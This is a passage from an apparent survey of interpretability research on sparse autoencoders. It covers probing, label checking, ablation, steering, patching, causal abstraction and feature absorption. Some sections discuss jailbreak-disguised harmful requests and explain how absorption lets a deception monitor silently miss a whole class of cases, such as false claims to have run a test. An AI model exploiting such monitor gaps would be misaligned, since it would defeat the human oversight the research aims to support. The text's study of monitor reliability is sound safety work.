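5. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without them.

The last step measures what a researcher would gain by adding SAEs to the tools already available. It also prevents the common error of picking the best SAE after seeing the test results. With many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the standard methods on some test set by luck, and the researcher would mistake that luck for an advantage.

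SAE probes did not help. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. They did not meaningfully improve performance with 2 to 1,024 training examples, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data. With up to half the training labels deliberately corrupted, an SAE probe did no better than an ordinary logistic probe.

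In eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on text that differed in kind from the training text, for example because it had been translated. SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary ones. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC dropped to 0.64, because the latent does not respond to the French phrase. The latent's label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

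An earlier study at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes did slightly better on one data set. It used each latent's highest activation across all the tokens of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the all-token approach on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat last-token probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the standard methods access to all the tokens, using a probe that learns which ones to attend to. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them and disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

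Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a task closer to safety work, detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B is harmful. They trained on 4,046 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks (additions to a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals). The 3,850 test examples came from other data sets and used other jailbreaks. Both sets included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text in the training set, or to put such a text in capital letters in the test set.

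- An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples.
- A probe on a single latent could not even fit the training data.
- A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The ordinary probe succeeded on new examples, but such success isn't guaranteed, since the deception probes in the previous section often failed on new kinds of lies.

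Peng and colleagues attribute such failures to the information lost when an SAE reconstructs the original vector. This explanation is incomplete, because losing information can help a probe generalise if what is lost is noise, which was the hope behind both studies. Smith and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training linear probes on the reconstructed vectors. These probes also did significantly worse on unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. They leave the cause open. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe would be detecting a mixture of several concepts.

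Peng and colleagues report a larger comparison with a similar result. Wu and colleagues generated texts for 500 concepts and found that four other methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did in Gemma 2 2B. These methods included a logistic probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

Templeton and colleagues had found an advantage for SAE latents in a narrower setting. For a few concepts, they built probe directions from the same handful of examples they had used to pick out a latent. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most strongly, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as expected. They cautioned that this might not matter in practice. It apparently doesn't matter for detection, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no benefit from SAEs even with very few examples.

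After these results, Google DeepMind's team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless.

### Suggesting concepts nobody thought to label

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that the studies tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In concept detection, the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and many other methods work well. They argue that SAEs are useful for finding concepts the researcher could not have specified in advance, such as those that make people click on a headline or those a model represents while it adds two numbers. A concept found this way may still be a familiar one, such as surprise.

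They offer two main examples. Movva and colleagues used SAEs to suggest what predicts the popularity of headlines and the party of speakers in the US Congress. Their latents had labels such as "economic inequality" and "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". This is evidence that SAEs can find patterns in a collection of texts, which is a different task from explaining how a model reasons. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to an audit when they used a related method to list the concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

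Templeton and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2024, with an example from their own work. They told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the response was that it had, although its architecture makes this impossible. Among the latents active just before the answer, they noticed one for inner conflict, which they might not have thought to build a probe for. When they amplified this latent, the response included the word and a statement that the model couldn't forget it. But the example is a single prompt, which they chose because it reliably produced a false answer.

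They also mention the Othello network, which encoded "my colour" and "the opponent's colour" where researchers had looked for black and white. They rightly point out that an SAE would not have started from the wrong assumption. However, it might not have found the right answer either. In a 2024 report that Templeton and colleagues cite, Robert Aizi found only 9 of 180 board features with SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this more carefully by looking for simpler ways to make the same discoveries. In one data set, linguists had labelled English sentences as grammatical or not. The activations of a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often conflicted with these labels, and when the researchers inspected the disputed sentences, many were indeed ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from the data set, and the majority verdict contradicted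 25% of the original labels. An ordinary logistic probe also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the sentences whose labels were wrong.

Another data set tested whether latents could tell human writing from ChatGPT text. One latent did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. It worked because of a flaw in the data, where the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers later found that they could have noticed this without an SAE, because the logistic probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

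Smith and colleagues also quickly found with SAEs that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the methods. They note that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the ordinary probes might otherwise have relied on the formatting. They also think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

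These cases support a modest version of the reply. Researchers could make the same discoveries with simpler methods, so the discoveries don't show that SAEs are necessary. But in the two data sets that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, researchers used an SAE to find the problem and then a probe to confirm it. An SAE also separates several patterns that a single probe would combine, and once someone has trained it, others can search the same list of features to answer new questions with little extra work. Smith and colleagues also expect SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and they see some promise in audits.

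The number of latents in an SAE also limits its use in auditing. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, an SAE is unlikely to have a separate latent for a concept that is rare in its training text, and the behaviour that most worries an auditor may be rare in that text. An auditor can therefore use latents to decide what to investigate, but cannot conclude from a missing latent that the model lacks the concept.

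## Checking what a feature means and whether the model uses it

Researchers usually name a latent after the texts that activate it, then check whether the name predicts further activations. To find out whether the language model uses the latent, they have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Automated labelling

An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers have a language model write the labels. Many follow a version of Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, in which a language model labels a latent based on passages that strongly activate it. The label's score depends on how well it predicts the latent's activation on other passages.

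The choice of those other passages matters a lot. Suppose a researcher runs a latent labeled "French text" on 10,000 texts, 1,000 of them French. The numbers below are invented.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |
| Not French | 2 | 8,998 | 9,000 |

The label "French text" fits 98 of the 100 texts that activate the latent, and probably all of the top 20. It would also do well in a test that mixes those 100 texts with 100 random inactive ones. About nine of the inactive texts would be French, so the label would give correct predictions for 98 active texts and about 91 inactive ones, or roughly 95% overall. Yet the latent stays inactive on 90% of French texts. It may respond only to French recipes, in which case the label is too broad, and an auditor who trusted the label and used the latent to find French text would miss most of it.

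Two numbers describe this result. Precision is the share of active texts that are French (98%), and recall is the share of French texts that activate the latent (9.8%). The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × hits / (active texts + French texts) = 2 × 98 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.18

A perfect match scores 1. To calculate recall, an auditor needs a collection of French texts gathered independently of the latent, which the labelling procedure doesn't provide.

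### Treating a concept as a set of inputs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, propose defining a match by this comparison. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it, and they use F1 to measure how much the two sets overlap. This follows Hinton's extensional reading of a hidden unit and adds a score for partial agreement.

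They distinguish three grades of success:

- *Detection*: the latent is active on every example of the concept, though it may be active on other inputs too.
- *Separation*: it is also inactive on every other input in the data.
- *Approximation*: the region of activation space where it is active also fits closely around the concept, without taking in large empty areas where new inputs might fall.

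The French latent fails even at detection. Passing at detection means little by itself, because a latent that is active on every text passes for any concept.

A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can separate a concept only if such a boundary can put all the concept's examples on one side and everything else on the other. The linear probe failed on "wig" and "leg" for the same reason.

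Zhang and colleagues tested real latents on a concept whose members are not in dispute, the first letter of a token. They used 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they took the latents active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen latents closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such latents favoured tokens with the letter in second place. They seem to track something like "this letter near the start", which has no ordinary word. A written rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

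The best latent for a concept can be better described by a different concept. Zhang and colleagues tested this with artificial, overlapping clusters. They chose the best latents for each cluster, then checked which cluster best described those latents. With ReLU SAEs, when a cluster's latents also covered all of another cluster, the second step led back to the original cluster only 17% of the time. An auditor who has found the best latent for deception should therefore check whether another concept describes it better.

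### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to replicate the main results of Templeton and colleagues on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" and their German and Japanese equivalents. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from ones about physics and beetles to ones about cappuccino. The latent also influenced the output. Given "My favorite drink is", the unmodified model continued with a margarita, but with the latent amplified it continued with coffee. Suppressing the latent removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian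 crop that Swedes have at breakfast. Some latents for more abstract concepts also behaved as their labels suggested, including one for regret and mourning and one for "would have" and similar phrases.

Other labels did not survive simple tests:

- A latent labelled "references to coffee" in layer 29 was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin".
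- A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was active on "exposure" in a passage about photography.
- A latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on the word "coffee" alone, but it was active on "cup of poison".
- A latent labelled as referring to climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

The coffin latent consistently tracks the letters "coff", and suppressing it has the effect one would expect from that description. Only the label is wrong, and more varied test passages would have exposed the mistake. The climate latent is harder to explain, because no ordinary topic comes up in nearly every token.

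The labels also did not reliably distinguish similar latents. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and compared the latents' scaled activations. The matching latent had the strongest activation for only two of the five lists. Across all layers, more than 150 latents had labels that mentioned coffee. Three had identical labels but responded to different words and changed the output in different ways.

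Interventions could produce strange results, which sometimes varied with strength. With the prompt "My favorite sport is", a latent for tennis changed the answer from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A latent for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8. One for pigeons changed "hummingbird" to "American Robin" at every reported strength. Interventions worked best in the middle layers. In early layers they tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers they had little effect.

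Ronge and colleagues selected these examples by hand and used short outputs, so their results do not measure how often labels fail. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern in safety-critical uses. This is a fair argument against trusting an unchecked label but a weaker one against SAEs, since some of the failures come from the labelling procedure and better labels might fix them.

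### Blinded checks and readings from the weights

A researcher who has already decided what a result means may judge the labels too generously. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a blinded check to guard against this. The paper's features come from the model's unembedding matrix instead of its activations. This matrix has one row of weights for each token and turns the final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. An SAE trained on the rows finds directions that related tokens share, such as one for "defect", "flaw" and "bug".

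A language model drafted labels from each feature's highest-scoring tokens. One of the researchers checked the 99 labels that appear in a set of figures and rated 85 as readable and 14 as describing only the form of a token, such as capital letters or leading spaces. For a blinded check, GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the top 20 tokens for each feature, without the labels or the claims made in the figures, and sorted the features into coherent, mixed and token form. Three separate runs all gave the same classification for 93.4% of the features. The majority classification matched the researcher's rating for 81.8% of the 99 labels, and where they differed, GPT-5.6 Sol had usually classified the feature as coherent.

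The high agreement between runs is weak evidence, because the same model with the same prompt is likely to repeat its mistakes. The comparison with the human ratings is more informative, but it only tests whether a group of tokens belongs together. In a separate, less favourable count by the researcher, only 66 of the 99 labels had both relevant tokens and an effect in the direction that the figure's interpretation required. For example, a feature for "happy" and "happily" slightly raised the score of "guilty" after a sentence about a jury. The feature's label is clear but doesn't help explain the prediction.

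Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe latents without using any texts. They multiply a latent's two directions by the weights that surround it in the model, which gives three kinds of information:

- The encoder direction and the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors show which tokens tend to switch the latent on.
- The decoder direction and the unembedding matrix show which next tokens the latent makes more likely.
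- The decoder direction and the weights of the next attention block show how the latent affects where the model looks for information. It can change what a token searches for or how strongly the token attracts attention from later ones.

For the second kind, Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and stood out clearly from the rest. On average, about a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the early layers and more than half did in the last one. When they used the encoder direction instead, the Llama pattern reversed, because latents in early layers mostly respond to input tokens. The shares depend on the thresholds, but the changes from layer to layer were stable when the researchers varied those thresholds.

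Latents that fail this test may still have a function. Some mainly direct attention, and the usual labels, drawn from the texts that activate a latent, would miss this because they describe only when the latent is active. Two latents that are active on the same texts can affect the model quite differently.

### Ablation

In ablation, researchers remove part of a model's activations and see how the output changes. For a latent with activation z and decoder direction d, they subtract z × d from the activation vector and run the rest of the model as usual. If a latent for French has activation 3, they subtract three times its direction and check whether the model still continues in French.

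The alternative is to remove the vector's whole projection on the direction. The two methods differ when features overlap. In the earlier example with three features in two units, A and B together give the vector (0.5, 0.87). Subtracting A's own contribution, (1, 0), leaves (−0.5, 0.87), which is B's pattern. Removing the projection on A's direction leaves (0, 0.87), so the ablation has also distorted B, which the researchers meant to leave alone.

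A correlation between a latent and French output could arise because French input causes both. If removing only the latent changes the output, the model must depend in some way on what was removed. But the change could be general damage, so the experiment needs a control. Liu and Deng compared each semantic latent with a non-semantic one from the same layer that was active at the same token and had a direction of similar length. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the semantic latent had a larger effect on the score of its top token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. They ran these tests on the prompt that activated each latent most strongly, where its effect is likely to be unusually large.

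They used the same method to test the latents that direct attention. In each set of tests, removing a latent that strongly shapes a token's attention query changed the relevant attention pattern, at the median, at least 43 times as much as removing its control.

When ablation has no effect, the model may still use the feature, as with the redundant neurons for "an". Strong activation isn't a reliable sign of use either. In a footnote that Ronge and colleagues point out, Templeton and colleagues report that a quick estimate based on a latent's influence on the output predicted the effect of removing the latent much better than its activation did. A list of the most active latents may therefore omit some of the most important ones.

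### Steering and AxBench

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, as in the experiments with coffee and tennis. It can show that later layers respond to the direction, which a correlation can't. But it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction, because researchers often add far more of it than the model would produce by itself.

Preserving a model's general abilities is not evidence that steering works. An Anthropic study by Durmus and colleagues (2024) steered 29 latents and found that strengths between −5 and 5 barely affected the model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues point out that steering a latent with no influence on the model would give the same result.

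*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the comparison on 500 concepts mentioned in the previous section, measured whether steering produces the intended concept. The researchers took the concepts from the labels of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that only repeats the word "coffee" therefore scores zero overall, even though it contains the concept. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept using some of the instructions and tested it on the others.

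| Method | Mean steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.17 |

These are averages over two layers in each of the two models. Prompting did best by a wide margin, and SAE latents did worse than even the simple difference of means. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the other methods had examples or instructions for the concept, while the SAE method relied on an automatically written label to pick the latent. A label that describes what activates a latent may not describe what amplifying the latent produces.

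Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) make this argument in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguished latents that mainly respond to a concept in the input from latents that mainly promote it in the output, and found that the two properties rarely occur together. After they filtered out latents with little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold and became competitive with those of trained methods. The poor result in *AxBench* may therefore come largely from choosing the wrong latents. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which shares several authors with *AxBench*, trained better steering directions and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. The new method also resisted some attacks that defeat an instruction in the prompt.

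Prompting is a natural alternative to steering for controlling a model. It is less relevant to an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a particular direction, because a prompt changes the whole computation and doesn't test any single part of it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the first prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the second is "The Colosseum is in the city of". Researchers run both prompts. They then run the first again but replace one activation vector, such as the one at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layer 10, with the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" in the same layer of the second run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the copied vector carries information that the model uses to answer.

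Unlike steering, patching uses values that the model produced, so the researchers don't have to choose a strength. It also tests a more specific claim than ablation, which might show only that the model fails without the vector. Patching shows that a different vector leads to a particular different answer. But copying a whole vector transfers every difference between the two prompts at that point. The vector from the second run might also encode "ancient" or "Italian", so the result doesn't show which feature produced the answer.

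To test one feature, researchers patch along a single direction. For a direction d of length 1, the patched vector is

x₁ + (d·x₂ − d·x₁) × d

where x₁ is the vector from the run they are changing and x₂ the vector from the other run. The reading along d then takes its value from the second run, and everything perpendicular to d stays the same.

### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

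These methods must start with a candidate direction. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows and searches for the directions that represent the algorithm's variables.

One of their test tasks gives a network four objects and asks whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and compares them. The search for the first variable works as follows:

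1. Take a base input such as (P, P, Q, R). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. Take a source input whose first pair doesn't match, such as (S, T, U, U).
3. Work out what the algorithm would do with the base input if the first variable came from the source. Neither pair would then match, so the answer would be "yes".
4. Rotate the network's activation space, swap the values of a few of the rotated axes from the source run into the base run, and rotate back.
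5. Adjust the rotation until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's on as many pairs of inputs as possible.

The share of agreements is called interchange intervention accuracy, and researchers measure it on pairs not used for training. In step 5, they change only the rotation, not the network's weights.

The rotation is necessary because a variable may lie along a direction that combines several units. Suppose two variables have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). In the base run, the first variable is 1 and the second is 0, which gives the vector (0.6, 0.8). In the source run, the values are reversed, which gives (−0.8, 0.6). Replacing only the first unit's base value with its source value gives (−0.8, 0.8). This changes the first variable from 1 to 0.16, but it also raises the second from 0 to 1.12. Swapping along the first variable's own direction changes that variable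 from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 0.

The researchers later used a version of the search on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The model had to say whether a price lay between two limits. They found directions for two true-or-false variables: whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper limit.

If the agreement is complete, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, express the requirement as an equation between two models of the same system, a detailed one and a simpler one:

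P_detailed(B̃ | do(a)) = P_simple(B̃ | do(ã))

Here "do(a)" means setting a part of the detailed model to the value a, ã is the corresponding value in the simple model, and B̃ is an outcome described in the simple model's terms. Setting the value in the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same probabilities as translating the value first and then setting it in the simple model. A correlation between two variables doesn't satisfy this condition, because the condition must hold when someone changes a value from outside.

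Englberger and Dhami also show why features in superposition fit badly into this scheme. If two concepts have perpendicular directions, a researcher can set each to any value without affecting the other, even if neither direction lies along a unit. But two units can't separately represent every combination of values for three concepts, so intervening on one concept may also change another. They therefore use a weaker mathematical condition for such cases. Their result is theoretical, and they don't measure how often this happens in real networks.

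### Effects through a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can have exactly the intended effect even though the direction plays no part in the model's normal computation. Their example is a network with three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always zero. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, and unit 1 is not connected to it.

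| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along units 1 and 2 equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In normal runs, only unit 3 carries the input to the output. The patch doesn't change unit 3, but it still changes the output from 1 to 5, which makes the patched direction look like the true path. The direction combines unit 1, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with unit 2, which could affect the output but never varies. Patching along it turns the difference in unit 1 into a change in unit 2, activating a path that is dormant in every normal run. Patching unit 3 also gives an output of 5, so a search based only on the results can't tell which path is the true one.

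Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 Small. In one task, the model had to work out which of two people receives an object. Using distributed alignment search, they found an effective direction in an MLP block, but most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. In the small network, the same check removes unit 1 from the direction and leaves unit 2, which is zero in both runs, so the patch then does nothing. In the GPT-2 task, they also found a direction in the residual stream that passed their checks, so the illusion doesn't always occur.

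Several of the researchers behind distributed alignment search argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad. It also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it could reject them. They attributed the illusions in GPT-2 to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, but credited the examples with advancing the field.

Researchers disagree partly about what a patch should establish. If they want only a reliable way to change the output, a dormant path may be enough. An auditor who wants to know what the model does without intervention needs evidence that the model normally uses the path, and should at least report how much of the effect remains after removing the part of the patch that the rest of the model cannot read. This check is simplest inside an MLP block, where a single matrix determines what the rest of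 the model can read. In the residual stream, many later components read the same vector, so it is harder to identify a part that none of them uses.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which fits the assumption that variables lie along directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption, and a network might encode a variable in a more complicated way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between the network and the algorithm can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions it can align any network with any algorithm.

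The reason is similar to the problem with powerful probes. The network only has to give each input its own activation vector and be able to produce the possible answers. The map can then identify which input produced a vector, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, change one of them, and return a vector that leads to the required output. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which can't do the task of identifying who receives the object, still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% with a sufficiently flexible map.

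Restricting the map to rotations avoids this result, but only by assuming that the code is linear. A restricted search can then miss a variable that the model uses, just as a linear probe can miss information that is present. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy.

Their experiment suggests a practical control. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and compare the scores, much as Hewitt and Liang compared a probe's accuracy on real and random tags. If a map scores equally well on both networks, its success is little evidence of what training produced. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that such questions are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. On that view, an alignment becomes credible by predicting the effects of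 interventions on new kinds of input.

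## Whether two decompositions find the same features

Ablation, steering and patching test a feature that the auditor already has. If that feature is a latent from an SAE, the auditor chose how many latents the SAE learned, how sparsely they activate and the random weights that training started from. A second auditor who chooses differently gets a different set of latents for the same model. Where the two sets disagree, some latents may reflect the auditors' choices more than the model.

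### Six latents or nine

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) to explain the problem. Suppose a network represents a coloured shape by adding a direction for its colour (red, green or blue) to a direction for its shape (circle, square or triangle). The six directions are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE could describe this network with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination.

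Both lists can rebuild a red circle exactly, but the L1 penalty, which adds up the latents' activations, differs:

- With six latents, "red" and "circle" are each active at strength 1, so the penalty is 2.
- With nine latents, only "red circle" is active. Its direction also has length 1, so it is (red + circle)/√2, and rebuilding the vector takes an activation of √2. The penalty is about 1.41.

The latents for the other eight compounds can stay at zero. A red circle has a projection of 0.71 on the direction for "red square". If each encoder direction is twice as long as the decoder direction and the added constant is −1.41, the "red square" latent is 2 × 0.71 − 1.41 = 0, while the "red circle" latent is 2 × 1.41 − 1.41 = 1.41, as required.

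Training therefore favours the nine compounds if the list has room for them, even though the network uses six directions. A penalty on the number of active latents also favours them, because a compound uses one latent instead of two. In a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, using a compound frees one of the K active latents for something else.

An auditor given the nine compound latents won't find one for "red". Removing "red circle" doesn't affect the colour of red squares, so a test of that latent could suggest that the model has no general use for colour. Smith points out that adding more latents makes this worse. With as many latents as training examples, an SAE could give every example its own latent and describe the data perfectly without explaining anything about the model.

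### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when a longer list replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and words that start with a capital "L". They detected such splits by training a probe on the best latent for a letter and then adding latents one at a time. If an added latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. This kind of splitting is manageable for an auditor because both latents are easy to find and combine.

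Absorption is harder to notice. A latent for a general concept does not activate on some cases it should cover, and a latent for a narrower concept activates instead. This happens when one concept implies another. For instance, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose the model represents this word as the sum of perpendicular "short" and "starts with S" directions, each of length 1. Two separate latents then have a penalty of 2, but a single latent along the sum has a penalty of 1.41, as with the red circle. The SAE can build the S direction into its "short" latent, keep its "starts with S" latent off for this word, and still reconstruct the vector perfectly.

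Unlike colour–shape compounds, absorption doesn't require extra latents. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, with feature 0 active on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%. The latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed one in five of the inputs that contained feature 0.

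They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using Google DeepMind's public SAEs and prompts that ask for a word's first letter. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction.

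To check whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent. Removing it affected the model's preference for the correct letter by far more than removing any other latent. When they repeated the test after deleting the latent's component along the probe's direction, the effect disappeared. The model's information about the first letter of "short" therefore passed through a latent that most people would label "short".

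Absorption makes a monitor miss a whole kind of case without any sign that it does. Suppose feature 0 in the artificial data is "deceptive claim" and feature 1 is "false claim to have run a test". A monitor based on the general latent gives no false alarms and catches 80% of deceptive claims, and every text that activates the latent fits its label. But the monitor misses every false claim to have run a test. Such claims are common enough to have their own latent, and a model could repeat them indefinitely without triggering an alarm. The auditor needs labelled examples of the missed kind to find the gap, and with enough of them a linear probe is a better detector than the latent. None of the public SAEs matched the probe on the first-letter task.

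Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if three conditions hold:

1. The probe identifies the first letter correctly, but all the main latents for that letter are silent.
2. Removing one other latent reduces the model's preference for the correct letter much more than removing any other.
3. That latent's direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe gets right. It rose with the number of latents in the SAE and with sparsity, and absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. In less sparse SAEs, the first-letter latents missed fewer words but responded to more words that don't start with the letter. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it doesn't count latents that are only partly suppressed or cases where several latents share the absorbed direction.

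*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a graded measure that includes partial absorption. The measure is how much of a word's projection on the probe direction comes from latents other than the main ones. The paper applies it to families of concepts as well as letters. *Tree SAE* (2026) addresses the cause of absorption in another way, by learning a hierarchy of features instead of a flat list.

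### Lists of different lengths

Leask and colleagues asked whether there is a size at which an SAE learns a canonical set of latents, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its latents breaks down into simpler ones. They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

One test of completeness inserts latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already covered this information and the combined SAE counts it twice. Among the 1,536 latents of the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59,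 compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE, so the smaller SAE had missed the phrase rather than just described it more coarsely.

To test whether latents are atomic, they trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents, treating each direction as an activation vector. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from four of them on average. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

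The parts resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, which supports the view that long lists contain compounds of entries that are separate in short lists. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance among the latents' directions. Some parts were also odd, such as "Californian cities" in the latent for the Android operating system, which may reflect where technology companies are based more than what Android means.

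Shorter lists therefore omit features, and longer ones add the missing features but also compounds. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several lengths and choose the one that suits the task. This advice is reasonable for steering or detection, where researchers can measure success, but an auditor looking for unknown features has no such measure for choosing a length.

### The same data with a different random start

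Two SAEs can disagree even if they have the same design, length and training data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

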